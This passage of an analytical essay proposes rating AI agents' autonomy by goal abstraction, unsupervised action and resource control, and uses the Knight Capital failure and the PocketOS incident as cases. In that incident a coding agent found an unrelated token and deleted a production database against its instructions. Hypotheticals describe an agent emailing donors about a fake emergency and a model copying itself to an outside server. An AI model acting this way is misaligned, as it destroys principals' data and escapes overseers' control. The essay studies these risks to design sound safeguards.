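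Kasirzadeh and Gabriel contrast an AI financial adviser that can only recommend trades with one that executes trades worth millions of dollars. The second, like a purchasing agent, is hard to place in their scheme because it needs no human intermediary but touches no physical object. Efficacy also depends partly on the agent's capability, while resource control covers only what is within its reach. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest that adding speed, scale and reversibility might improve their scheme, and all three affect how much a principal can lose.

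### Listing resources and what they open

An assessor can start by listing what the delegate has under seven headings, and then work out what each item gives access to.

| Resource | What the purchasing agent has | What that might open |
|---|---|---|
| Money | $60,000 a month | More than $60,000, if no software enforces the budget |
| Credentials | A login to a supplier's website | Annual contracts, saved payment details, delivery addresses |
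| Computing power | A rented server | Extra servers, charged to the company |
| Data | Past orders, stock counts and a shared folder | Suppliers' confidential prices, and any password someone saved in the folder |
| Equipment | None | Storage space in 20 workshops, which deliveries can fill |
| Legal authority | Permission to order in the company's name | Debts that the company must pay |
| Other agents | A forecasting agent that answers its questions | Whatever the forecasting agent can reach, if it also accepts instructions |

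The assessor adds everything in the last column to the list and repeats the exercise until nothing new appears. For example, a password in the shared folder might open the accounts department's email, which might receive the links for resetting the company's bank password. The agent could then reach the bank in three steps, although each person who granted access thought they were granting something minor.

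Read access isn't always level 1. An agent that can read a folder containing a working password can use the password, unless something prevents it from connecting to the account. An agent that can read customers' details and send email can leak those details. Level 1 is right only if the agent can't act on what it reads except by advising someone.

The inventory should include all the access the agent has, including access that a well-behaved agent would never use. Anthropic warns that people can exploit even a well-trained model through an overly permissive tool or an exposed environment. For example, a fraudster who tricks the purchasing agent with a false invoice could gain the use of everything the agent can reach.

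### Agents that buy through connected accounts

People who use a personal AI agent decide much of what it controls, usually by connecting one account at a time. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, reported for Fortune that OpenAI's Dots agents can browse the web, send emails and make purchases on their own initiative, depending on which accounts the user connects. In December 2026, OpenAI extended Dots from subscribers paying $100 a month to those paying $20.

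Each Dot has its own cloud computer, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026). Parvez's *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse* (Engadget, 2026) reports that Dots and Meta's rival agent, Muse, can both access emails, logins and calendars.

No single rating for resource control fits all Dots. A Dot that can only read its user's calendar is at level 1. One with access to an email account and a shop that has the user's credit card on file is probably at level 3. Many websites send password-reset links by email, so access to the email account may also let the Dot into accounts that the user never meant to connect.

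Suppose a user tells such an agent to spend no more than $200 a month on groceries. The shop has a credit card on file with a $5,000 limit, and the user looks at the statement once a month. The $200 is only an instruction, so if the agent misunderstands it or a website tricks the agent, it can keep spending up to the card's limit. A prepaid card with $200 on it would bring the agent down to level 2 without changing its task.

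The agent also may not stop when the user is busy or away. Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026), a guide for developers, describes agents that are mostly inactive and start work when a timer goes off or an event arrives, such as a message from another program. They can work this way indefinitely without direct supervision. An agent like this could reorder groceries throughout a user's three-week holiday.

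### How much the agent could lose before someone stopped it

Two agents at level 3 can put very different amounts at risk. An assessor should therefore also estimate the exposure, the most that the principal could lose before someone notices and stops the delegate:

exposure = the smaller of (a) the enforced ceiling and (b) the rate of loss × the time to notice and stop.

An enforced ceiling is a limit that blocks further losses even if the delegate tries to exceed it. A budget in the delegate's instructions isn't an enforced ceiling, and neither is an alarm that tells staff the delegate has gone over budget. Without an enforced ceiling, the total loss is limited only by how fast losses occur and how long they continue.

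The purchasing agent can place 30 orders of $2,000 in a day, which would use up its entire monthly budget of $60,000. At a normal pace it would spend about $2,000 a day. The order limits therefore allow it to spend 30 times faster than the company intended, even though they seem strict.

If the budget exists only in the instructions, the agent could do the same again the next day. Three days on which nobody reads the log could cost $180,000. The faulty run described earlier, from Friday morning to Monday afternoon, could cost $240,000, because it covers four calendar days with a new allowance of 30 orders each day, or 120 orders in total.

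If the company's bank or ordering software enforces the budget, the exposure falls to $60,000 however long the log goes unread, unless the unread days include the end of a month. In that case, the agent gets a second budget and the exposure is $120,000.

The company could also lower the order limit to $500 or have staff read the log twice a day. The next table compares these changes for a budget that nobody enforces. It assumes that the ordering software allows 30 orders a day and, where staff read the log twice, no more than 15 between readings.

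| Order limit | Readings per day | Most the agent can spend between readings | Most it can spend in three unread days |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | One | $60,000 | $180,000 |
| $2,000 | Two | $30,000 | $180,000 |
| $500 | One | $15,000 | $45,000 |
| $500 | Two | $7,500 | $45,000 |

Lowering the order limit helps more than reading the log twice a day, and it still works when everyone is away. Reading the log twice a day makes no difference over a long weekend. It may not help on working days either, unless the software also spreads out the orders, because the agent could place all 30 orders in the minute after the first reading.

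The drawback of the $500 limit is that a person would have to place or approve larger orders. The agent could get around the limit by splitting a $1,500 order into three, but that wouldn't raise the exposure, because the three parts would use three of the day's 30 orders.

All these figures depend on the software rejecting a thirty-first order. If it doesn't, the agent can spend as fast as suppliers will accept orders, and the company's exposure could reach the total credit those suppliers will give it.

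A company's loss can also be smaller than the amount spent, or much larger. If the agent buys $60,000 of unwanted gloves and the suppliers take them back for a 15% fee, the company loses $9,000. The solvent that a workshop had nowhere to store cost $1,900, but a fire could destroy the building. An assessor should first calculate the spending, which is easier, and then look for low-cost actions that could cause much larger losses.

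### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The American broker Knight Capital had a limit that nothing enforced, according to *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

Knight used an automated router called SMARS to send customers' share orders to the market. The router divided each order into smaller ones and was supposed to stop sending them once the original order was filled. In late July 2012 Knight installed new code on the router's servers, but a technician missed one of the eight. That server still contained an old trading function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight had moved the code that counted how many shares Power Peg had already traded, and nobody had tested Power Peg since.

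The new code reused a setting that had once switched Power Peg on. On August 1, orders with that setting reached the eighth server, which kept sending out smaller orders because it received no signal that the original orders were complete. In about 45 minutes, the 212 small customer orders it was handling led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, and left Knight with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and $3.15 billion of shares it had sold without owning. Knight lost over $460 million.

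Some of these trades built up in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected the limit to anything that could block orders. Its main tool for monitoring risk relied entirely on people watching a screen that didn't display the limits, so they had to know them already. The tool also fell behind when trading was heavy, as it did that morning. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups.

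The loss averaged a little over $10 million a minute, so disconnecting the router after five minutes would still have left a loss of about $50 million. The unwanted positions grew by an average of roughly $2.5 million a second, so a working limit of $2 million would have stopped the orders almost immediately. Knight lost about 7% of the value of its unwanted positions, which on $2 million would be $140,000. These are rough averages, but they show that when losses build up this fast, a position limit can reduce them much more than a quick reaction can.

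Knight's staff didn't react quickly either, although they had some warning. Starting at about 8:01 am, before the market opened at 9:30, an internal system sent a group of them 97 emails that referred to the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. Senior staff noticed the positions growing when the market opened, but they couldn't quickly tell where the trades were coming from because the account also held positions from other sources.

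Knight also had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system. Its technology team tried to fix the router while it was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which activated the old function on those servers too. Stopping the problem took much longer than noticing it, so an assessor who measured only the time to notice would have badly underestimated the exposure.

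Knight had reviewed its controls the year before. Staff listed the existing ones and confirmed that they worked, but didn't consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In October 2011, after losing nearly $7.5 million because a trading desk used test data by mistake, the firm made changes aimed at that particular error. A ceiling on the firm's total position would have helped in 2012 even though nobody had predicted the fault.

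In October 2013 the SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay $12 million to settle its first case under a 2010 rule on brokers' access to markets. The rule requires brokers to have controls that block orders that would exceed preset financial limits.

### The database that PocketOS lost in nine seconds

Reacting quickly doesn't help when a single action causes the whole loss. On April 24, 2026, an AI agent deleted the main database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. PocketOS's founder, Crane, described the event in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* about 30 hours later, before anyone knew whether the data was recoverable.

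The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine job in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing changes. When a credential didn't match, the agent tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. It searched for a credential that would let it do this and found one in a file unrelated to its task.

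The credential was an API token, which works like a password for software. Crane had created it to add and remove web addresses, and hadn't realised that it could also delete the live database. The agent used it to delete the database with one command. Railway's system also deleted the volume's backups, so the most recent backup PocketOS could use was three months old.

Abdelwahab gave Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The token had account-wide access, the broadest kind available. Crane had complained that Railway didn't offer tokens with narrower permissions. Abdelwahab wrote that it did, but that the process for creating a token didn't make the choice clear. Both had reasons to blame someone else, but they agree that the agent found a token with far more access than its task required, and that Railway's system carried out the command without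 requiring confirmation.

The agent's effective resource control was at least level 3, because it could read files on the computer, one file contained the token, and the token opened everything in the Railway account, including the live database and its backups. Someone who rated the agent from its assignment, without following the inventory this far, might have put it at level 2, since PocketOS could presumably rebuild a test environment.

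In *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business*, an article published by IBM (Aquino, 2026), Crane says he was at his computer and watched the deletion happen in nine seconds, then started getting texts because systems were going down. Under the exposure formula, a shorter time to notice would have made no difference. The only useful number for an action like this is the ceiling, which was everything the token could delete.

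According to Crane, PocketOS's agent had been instructed not to run destructive commands unless the user asked. When Crane questioned the agent afterwards, it listed the rules it had broken and said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only the test environment. That explanation may be accurate, but a language model can also give plausible reasons that weren't the real ones. The list of broken rules is better evidence, because Crane could compare it with the instructions. He concluded that such instructions are "advisory, not enforcing", and that limits have to be built into the systems that carry out the agent's commands.

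Tools that offer only a fixed set of operations limit an agent that uses them, but a company also has to check which other routes are open to the agent. Railway was already promoting such tools before the deletion, and Abdelwahab wrote that they make it impossible for an agent to "go rogue". The PocketOS agent, however, got around Railway's existing safeguards by using a different route.

### Undoing an action and undoing its consequences

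Railway recovered the data. Crane posted on April 27, three days after the deletion, that Railway's chief executive had just told him about the recovery (Tom's Hardware, 2026). Abdelwahab explained that Railway keeps separate disaster backups in another location, even if a customer has set up none of its own. Someone who looked only at the database might conclude that the deletion was reversible.

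On the Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. Farrant (2026), in *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds*, put the outage at more than 30 hours. Restoring the data on Monday didn't undo the disruption to Saturday's customers.

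Reversibility is how fully, how quickly and at what cost people can undo an action and its consequences. An assessor has to judge the consequences separately because they can outlast an action that was easy to undo. The purchasing agent's actions and their consequences can be reversible to different degrees.

| What the agent does | Can the company undo it? | What might remain |
|---|---|---|
| Orders too many gloves | Yes, by returning them | A return fee, and less money until the refund arrives |
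| Orders steel cut to size | No | Steel that the company may never use |
| Cancels a delivery of compressor parts | Yes, by ordering them again | Several days of lost work while a workshop waits |
| Emails one supplier another's prices | No | A weaker position in later negotiations |

Cancelling the order for the compressor parts looks harmless if the assessor considers only whether someone can order them again. Anthropic's estimate that 0.8% of agents' tool calls were irreversible has a similar limitation, because the classifier labelled each call without information about what happened later. An email to a customer rightly counts as irreversible, but a change to a booking might also count if someone corrects it only after the customer has gone home.

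A system's actions can also affect people who had no part in the delegation. Knight could sell the shares it had bought by mistake, but its trades had already moved prices. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half the trading. Other investors traded at those prices, and Knight couldn't reverse their trades. A ceiling based on what the principal can afford to lose may therefore be too high to protect everyone else.

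Whether an action can be reversed may depend on how it is carried out, so an assessor should test whichever route the agent will use. Before the PocketOS deletion, a customer who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to change their mind, but a deletion command sent by software took effect immediately. A Railway employee explained the difference to another customer who had lost a database that month, in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026). Anyone who had tested the website and then given an agent a token would have wrongly concluded that the agent's deletions could be reversed. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to commands sent by software.

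An untested recovery process is also a poor reason to lower an estimate of exposure. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether it could recover the data. The data was eventually recovered, but PocketOS couldn't have counted on that when it gave the agent access.

The workshop company can find out how much misspent money it could recover by placing a few small orders with its main suppliers, trying to cancel them after different delays, and recording the refunds. Suppose suppliers refund 85% of an order cancelled within 48 hours and nothing after that. If the agent misspends $60,000 a day for three days and staff then cancel the orders, the company recovers 85% of the last two days' $120,000, or $102,000, and loses the remaining $78,000 of the $180,000 spent. If staff take two more days to cancel, it loses the full amount.

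## Whether the three dimensions are separate and sufficient

The workshop company's purchasing agent is at level 3 on all three dimensions. It has to work out how to keep the workshops stocked at low cost, staff read its log the next morning, and it spends a budget that 20 workshops share. If the three ratings always rose and fell together, a company could record only one. An assessor can check whether they do by holding two ratings fixed and trying to change the third.

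### Changing one rating at a time

The company can easily change one dimension of the purchasing agent's autonomy without changing the other two. If it tells the agent to restock every workshop to a listed quantity each Friday, goal abstraction falls to level 2, while the budget and the morning log stay the same. If the log goes to a mailbox that nobody opens, unsupervised action rises to level 4, but the instruction and the budget don't change. If the company replaces the budget with a prepaid card holding $500 a week, only resource control falls.

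More extreme systems are a harder test, because a hidden link between two dimensions would be most obvious there.

| System | Goal abstraction | Unsupervised action | Resource control |
|---|---|---|---|
| A router that divides customers' share orders by fixed rules, with no working limit on its trades | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| A research agent that spends a month reading public reports to find out what would make the workshops more competitive | 4 | 3 | 1 |
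| A monitor that scans new legislation and posts briefings for a supervisor to read | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| A tool that updates an official record each time an official tells it to | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| An agent whose job is to rescue a failing company, with access to its bank and contracts, but which needs a director's approval for every action | 4 | 1 | 4 |

The router resembles Knight Capital's. The monitor and the record tool come from *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026), and the research agent and the rescue agent are hypothetical. The monitor and the research agent differ only in goal abstraction. The router and the rescue agent both have no limit on their assets, but the router has nothing to decide and nobody to stop it, while the rescue agent decides nearly everything and can't act until a director agrees.

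The rescue agent's access to the bank matters even though one could argue that the agent controls nothing while a director approves each action. Directors get tired, and Anthropic's paid testers approved most of the dangerous commands put in front of them. If the director stops reading the requests, the agent already has that access.

The router is hard to place on a single ladder. On the ladder that Zheng and colleagues use at ExxonMobil, an agent's scope and its freedom from supervision rise together, from individual tasks at A1 to a whole system at A4. The router does one narrow task without supervision, so it fits A1 by scope and A4 by oversight.

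Other researchers draw some of the same distinctions. The glossary of *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes an agent's action space (the tools, permissions and systems available to it) from its autonomy (how independently it acts). The experiments in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) vary an AI system's autonomy while keeping its efficacy, generality and goal complexity the same. This is evidence that people can describe systems whose autonomy varies independently of those properties, but not that companies often build them.

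The dimensions aren't fully independent. Four levels on each of three dimensions give 64 possible profiles, but there is no practical difference between some of them. If nobody read the legislation monitor's briefings, its unsupervised action would rise to level 4, but it could still only post briefings. When the instruction is a single fixed action, approving the plan also approves the action, so levels 1 and 2 of unsupervised action are equivalent.

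### How a change in one dimension affects the others

Although the ratings can vary separately, changing one of them often has consequences for the others.

An abstract goal makes review harder. If the instruction is to order 500 pairs of gloves, anyone who can read the log can check whether the system did so. If the instruction is to keep costs low, the reviewer has to know what the workshops have in stock, what they will use and what other suppliers charge. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* makes the same point about complex goals. People can check a program that summarises documents by comparing its summaries with human ones, but it is much harder to evaluate an agent that plans far ahead or trades one value against another.

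Suppose that staff at the workshop company recognise 90% of bad orders under the exact instruction and 60% under the vague one. If the company changed only the instruction, from exact to vague, staff would miss 40% of bad orders instead of 10%. The log would still arrive at the same time each morning, so an assessor who looked only at the review schedule would not notice the difference.

Approving a plan can lower goal abstraction as well as unsupervised action. Once a manager has approved a detailed list of orders, the agent has nothing important left to decide when it places them. But the agent had to interpret "low cost" when it drew up the list, so the assessor should rate drawing up the list and placing the orders separately.

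An agent can sometimes use its resources to avoid review. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a system in which coding agents help scientists run computing workflows. The agents may edit files in a user's workflow and data folders without asking. They must ask before editing anything else in the user's home directory, because an agent that could edit its own configuration might change what it needs permission for. Access to that one file could remove the review of everything else. The purchasing agent could also use money to avoid review, by hiring a freelancer to phone in orders that the company's software would refuse.

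Finally, time without review multiplies losses. If nothing enforces the purchasing agent's monthly budget, a lower order limit protects three times as much money when staff read the log every three days as when they read it daily. The company therefore needs to know how often staff read the log to judge how much a lower limit is worth.

These links can make the ratings correlate. Safin and Balta recommend giving an agent less reach when people supervise it less, so a company that followed their advice would tend to give its least supervised agents low resource control. A company that used a ladder like ExxonMobil's might have the opposite pattern, with trusted agents rated higher on all three dimensions. Either pattern would result from the company's own policy, and the agents that don't fit the pattern are the ones the company most needs to find. The company should therefore keep all three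 ratings even if two of them match for 95 of its 100 agents.

### Whether resource control is a kind of autonomy

One could object that resource control measures power, or how much is at stake, rather than autonomy. A courier carrying a $1 million painting along a fixed route is no freer than one carrying a pizza. Likewise, the trading router doesn't get to decide anything more when it is given more capital.

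One reply is that the resources a delegate may commit without asking are part of its discretion. Falcone and Castelfranchi, in *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy*, argue that an agent becomes more autonomous as its client specifies less of the task, gives up more of the checking and leaves more decisions to the agent. An agent that can commit $2,000 has more decisions left to it than one that can commit $20, because it can also choose options that cost between $20 and $2,000.

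Falcone and Castelfranchi also recognise an older meaning of autonomy, not having to depend on others. In this sense, an agent is more autonomous the less it relies on its client for the resources its task needs. *Founding Autonomy* (Castelfranchi and Falcone, 2004) later made this part of their definition, in which an agent is autonomous from someone with respect to a particular resource and a particular goal, and otherwise depends on them. If the purchasing agent has to ask for money every Monday, the company has 52 chances a year to refuse. If the company gives it a line of credit instead, it loses those chances even if the agent spends no more than before.

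These replies are convincing for an agent that makes choices, but they don't help much with the router. The router follows the same rules whatever it controls, so a high rating for resource control measures its power without discretion. The company still has to know about that power before it lets the router run, so dropping the dimension would be a mistake. But a high rating doesn't show that a system thinks for itself, because the profile records how much a principal has handed over, which is slightly different from how independent the system is.

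### Other ways to divide autonomy

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use four dimensions, each with levels from 0 to 5: autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. Autonomy is how far an agent can act without external direction, and generality is the range of tasks and domains it can handle. They plot several systems, including the Go program AlphaGo and Waymo's self-driving car.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
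|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Waymo car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

AlphaGo and the self-driving car are only one level apart on autonomy. AlphaGo chooses its own moves, though people start and end its games, while the car handles most traffic by itself and may ask for help in unusual cases. They differ much more in efficacy, because AlphaGo can affect only a simulated board, while the car can hit someone.

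The car also scores 4 for goal complexity, because it must plan a route, avoid obstacles and balance safety, speed and comfort. Its goal is only at about level 2 on the working scale, because the car's makers have settled most of those trade-offs. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate how complex a goal the agent can pursue, whereas goal abstraction is how much the principal left undecided. They mention interpreting underspecified objectives only at level 5, the top of their scale, but a manager can give a vague instruction even to a very simple program.

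Safin and Balta use only two dimensions, autonomy and agency. Autonomy is how much human involvement a system requires, and they adapt it from the five user roles of Feng and colleagues. Agency is what the system can perceive and affect. It ranges from reasoning about supplied text, through read-only access to outside sources, to making changes. Level 4 covers changes that are easy to reverse, such as drafts, and level 5 covers changes that are hard to reverse, such as payments.

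Safin and Balta's agency scale distinguishes a draft from a payment better than resource control does. They argue that whether an action can be reversed depends on the action itself, regardless of who authorises it. A human signature doesn't make a payment easier to recover, but a payment is easier to cancel if the system holds it as a draft.

Safin and Balta's two dimensions leave out the goal. In one of their examples, a public body uses an agent to sort incoming documents and email them to the right department. The body originally planned to have an expert approve each email, but dropped this as the sorting became more accurate, and the agent now refers only doubtful cases to a person. Safin and Balta say that high autonomy was attractive partly because the task had a well-defined criterion for success. If the same agent, with the same email account, were told to improve relations between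 departments, its position on both axes would stay the same, although few public bodies would let it do that unsupervised.

Scharre (2015), in *Between a Roomba and a Terminator*, proposed three dimensions of autonomy for military robots, which he regards as independent. The first is the relationship between human and machine. The machine may stop and wait for a person, act while a person watches and can intervene, or act with nobody able to intervene. The second is the machine's complexity, which ranges from a simple mechanical response to behaviour that nobody could predict from reading its code. The third is the type of decision being automated.

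The human–machine relationship is close in meaning to unsupervised action. Complexity is a poor guide to what a principal has handed over, and Scharre admits that its categories have no clear boundaries, so people disagree about where a given machine belongs. The type of decision is the most useful addition. Scharre and Horowitz's *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2015) lists the functions involved in using a weapon, including identifying targets, choosing among them, deciding when to fire and homing in. A missile that steers itself towards a target a person chose is autonomous in homing but not in choosing. Rating each kind of action separately captures this distinction.

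Scharre's example of a land mine and a toaster exposes a weakness in the working scale. Both use simple mechanical switches and work without a human once someone has activated them, so each would get 1 for goal abstraction and 4 for unsupervised action. Neither controls much that its owner would miss, so an assessor might give both a 2 for resource control. The two devices would then have the same profile, even though the mine does far more harm. The resource score reflects the owner's loss of one cheap explosive but leaves out the injury to whoever steps on it. The profile therefore isn't sufficient by itself, and the assessor has to estimate separately what the system could do to people outside the arrangement.

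*Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (Yang, 2026) uses many more dimensions. It proposes a personal agent whose autonomy is a vector, with separate settings for planning, reading, writing, testing, recovering from errors, installing software, using networks, sending messages, deploying software and spending. The user sees a single number from 0, where the agent only explains, to 5, where it runs scheduled jobs with nobody present. Each number corresponds to a ready-made policy for all ten activities. Yang hasn't built the system.

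The vector would suit someone configuring an agent, who may well want it to read freely but ask before it spends. But most of what it adds is a rating of unsupervised action repeated for ten kinds of activity, because Yang deals with permissions and goals elsewhere in the design. Two agents that can spend without asking could have identical vectors even if one had $50 and the other had the company's bank account. An assessor who rates purchasing and messaging separately on the three dimensions gets the same detail and also records the goal and assets behind each.

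### Whether less autonomy means less danger

People might be tempted to treat the system with the lower profile as the safer one. Four imagined cases test that assumption.

A trading firm gives a program $1 million and tells it to use no other funds. A compliance officer checks each day's trades for anything obviously illegal. The program can read the firm's internal data, and it learns that buying shares just before the firm's customers do is very profitable. The officer sees only a list of trades that look ordinary. On paper, the program might rate level 3 for goal abstraction and unsupervised action, and level 2 for resource control if the firm can easily afford to lose the money.

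A charity asks an agent to plan a fundraising campaign and to show the charity the plan before doing anything else. The agent decides that it can't judge the plan without a trial, so it emails 5,000 donors about an emergency that doesn't exist. The charity then rejects the plan. The charity thought the agent was at level 2 for unsupervised action, but only the instruction barred the agent from using the mailing list.

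A laboratory's testers ask a model to build a version of itself that can run without them. The model copies itself to a server outside the test environment. The testers don't notice the copy and decide that the attempt failed. The model has done what they asked, but its copy has no reviewer and can use any resources the server can access.

Finally, a company tells a system to choose its own goals. It chooses some that sound harmless, such as making fewer errors and earning enough to cover its costs. A few months later its builders no longer know what it is doing or how to give it instructions, but they don't ask because it pays them well. This system is at level 4 on all three dimensions.

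A less autonomous system isn't necessarily less dangerous. The trading program has the lowest autonomy profile of the four systems and harms customers every day, while the system that chose its own goals has the highest and may be running an honest business. How much harm a system does also depends on what it can access, who bears the losses and whether its task rewards something harmful.

Comparing the profiles of two different systems is a weak guide to which is more dangerous, but lowering one of a system's effective ratings, with its task and setting unchanged, will usually reduce the harm it can do. The trading program couldn't have traded ahead of customers if the firm had denied it access to their orders. The charity could have withheld the mailing list until the charity had approved the plan, and the laboratory could have cut off the test machine's access to other servers. The system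 that chose its own goals may be harmless today, but if it proves harmful, its builders have no obvious way to limit the damage.

### What else might deserve a rating

Dimensions are easy to add, and *The Autonomous Agency Scale* (2026) has seven, which closely follow the design of current AI agents. Each of its six assessments came from a single rater, who in one case was also the system's developer. A new dimension should be able to vary while the others stay fixed, it should sometimes change a principal's decision, and different raters should be able to agree on how to rate it.

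The requirement that raters agree rules out some ratings that would be useful, such as how badly an action needs a human to step in. In *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing* (2026), three annotators used the same rubric to decide which of 56 agent actions called for an intervention. They flagged 8, 6 and 15 actions, and no action was on all three lists. Cohen's kappa for the three pairs of annotators was 0.35, 0.09 and −0.18. The negative value means that pair agreed less often than chance would predict.

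Raters agree more when questions are concrete. The three judges in *AgentStripes* (2026) agreed closely on how well an agent's code repository specified the inputs to its tools (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.95) and documented the agent's limits (0.81). Alpha was 0.00 for whether the agent's instructions were explicit, but 75 of those 76 ratings were identical, so they varied too little for alpha to measure agreement well. The three existing dimensions still need evidence that raters agree on them.

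| Candidate | Can it vary by itself? | Would it change the decision? | Could raters agree? | Where to put it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Yes | Yes | Moderately, unless they have test results | Beside the profile |
| Generality | Mostly | Sometimes | Unknown | With capability |
| Setting | Yes | Yes | On the facts, but not on one scale | In the description of the use |
| Adaptation | Yes | Yes | Probably, as a yes-or-no question | In a note on how long the ratings last |
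| Number of agents | Mostly | Yes | Yes, by counting | In the choice of what to rate |

Capability is the strongest candidate for a fourth dimension. Safin and Balta point out that a more capable model may need less supervision for the same job. But the profile describes how much freedom a system has, not what it could do with that freedom. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) merges capability and autonomy by defining an agent's autonomy as the most complex task it can reliably finish, so a very capable model counts as highly autonomous even if nobody has connected it to anything.

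Capability is also hard to judge without testing. The experts in *Future of Work with AI Agents* agreed only moderately about it, even though the researchers sought additional reviews to keep the ratings for each task close together. Tests on the actual job would provide better evidence than another four-level rating.

Generality matters less once an assessor rates one kind of action at a time. If two agents buy gloves under the same instruction, limits and reviews, it makes little difference that one can also write poetry. Generality can matter when an agent has access that nobody meant it to use. A fixed script in place of PocketOS's coding agent would have stopped with an error message instead of finding a way to delete the database. An assessor who finds such access should therefore worry more about it if the agent is general.

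A change in the setting can change how much autonomy a system's owners decide to give it, even when the system stays the same. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) gives the example of a trading agent whose owners evaluated it under assumptions about market volatility. If the market crashes, the evaluation no longer supports the freedom they gave the agent, although its model, tools and credentials are the same. The owners might then restrict its positions, require approval for each trade or let it only make recommendations.

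But settings don't form a scale. The legislation monitor would need a different kind of care in a hospital than in a stock exchange. The assessor should include the setting, and the people whom mistakes could hurt, in the description of what they are rating. These details would also distinguish the land mine from the toaster. If either the setting or the people at risk change, the assessor should rate the system again.

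*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) groups ways of evaluating agents under five dimensions: interaction with the environment, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour, temporal coherence (whether an agent stays consistent over time), and learning and adaptation. An agent that rewrites its own instructions or builds up new skills may behave differently next month under the same permissions. Shajari argues that its authority shouldn't survive such a change just because it is nominally the same agent. Such changes also affect how long a rating stays valid, so noting that an agent can change itself is more useful than scoring how much it learns.

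Assessors can easily overlook the number of agents, even though it is easy to count. Suppose the workshop company replaces its purchasing agent with 20 agents, one for each workshop, and lets each place two orders a day of up to $2,000. An assessor who looks at only one agent will see a limit of $4,000 a day, well below the old agent's $60,000, but together the 20 can spend $80,000 a day. If they all use the same model and misread the same supplier's price list, they may well do so on the same morning, and the same storekeeper will have to notice the errors.

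Passing work between agents adds to the problem. Safin and Balta say this increases autonomy, because another agent takes over a job that a person would have done, and they warn that the resulting errors are harder to trace. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) suggests that agents may need separate rules for which permissions they can pass on, since an agent that is good at its own job may misjudge whether another agent is trustworthy. The assessor should rate agents as a group if they share a budget or a reviewer, or can give one another work.

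## Combining the three ratings

A company with several agents may want to know which has the most autonomy, but three ratings for each agent don't directly give a ranking. The purchasing agent's profile is (3, 3, 3), in the order goal abstraction, unsupervised action and resource control. If the company tells it to restock from a fixed list, the profile falls to (2, 3, 3). The company can tell without a formula that the agent now has less autonomy, because one rating has fallen and none has risen.

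### Comparing profiles without arithmetic

One profile exceeds another if it is at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. Mathematicians call this dominance. This comparison doesn't depend on how far apart the levels are or which dimension matters most, so two managers with opposite priorities will get the same result.

However, dominance often leaves two systems unranked. The purchasing agent exceeds the legislation monitor (2, 3, 1) and the tool that updates an official record (1, 1, 3). But it cannot be ranked against the share-order router (1, 4, 4), the research agent (4, 3, 1) or the rescue agent (4, 1, 4), because each of these is higher on at least one rating and lower on another. Among these six systems, dominance ranks only 5 of the 15 pairs. Across all 64 profiles on the working scale, it ranks 936 of the 2,016 pairs, a little under half.

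The router and the purchasing agent differ a great deal, so leaving them unranked does not mean they are equally autonomous. To rank them, someone has to decide how much a vague goal matters compared with an unread log.

Dominance can still settle some comparisons when ratings are uncertain. Suppose the assessor could only narrow the purchasing agent's resource control to between 2 and 4. Its profile would still exceed the legislation monitor's, because even a 2 is above the monitor's 1. The comparison with the record tool would stay open until someone found out whether the rating was 2.

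*Autonomous Systems* (Sifakis, 2018) describes a similar ordering for engineers. It divides autonomy into five independent functions: perceiving the surroundings, keeping a model of them, choosing goals, planning, and adapting to change. A system becomes more autonomous in one function when the machine takes over work a person did. If one system automates only planning and another only perceiving, neither is more autonomous than the other.

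Sifakis compares only agents that pursue identical goals. This is sensible because a chess robot's board is fully visible and unambiguous, so comparing its perception with a self-driving car's would mostly reflect the difference between their tasks. This may also be why a single ladder works tolerably well for cars, which all do the same job. Autonomy profiles can compare agents with different jobs, but only by how much their principals have delegated to them. The comparison is most useful for two versions of one agent, such as the purchasing agent before and after a change to its instructions.

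### Adding, multiplying and taking the highest

A manager who wants every pair of systems ranked will probably try to combine the three ratings into one number, most obviously by adding them, multiplying them or taking the highest. The table shows the result of each method for the router and the purchasing agent, first with the original labels and then with level 4 relabelled as 10.

| Method | Router (1, 4, 4) | Purchasing agent (3, 3, 3) | Higher |
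|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 9 | 9 | Neither |
| Product | 16 | 27 | Purchasing agent |
| Maximum | 4 | 3 | Router |
| Sum, with level 4 called 10 | 21 | 9 | Router |
| Product, with level 4 called 10 | 100 | 27 | Router |
| Maximum, with level 4 called 10 | 10 | 3 | Router |
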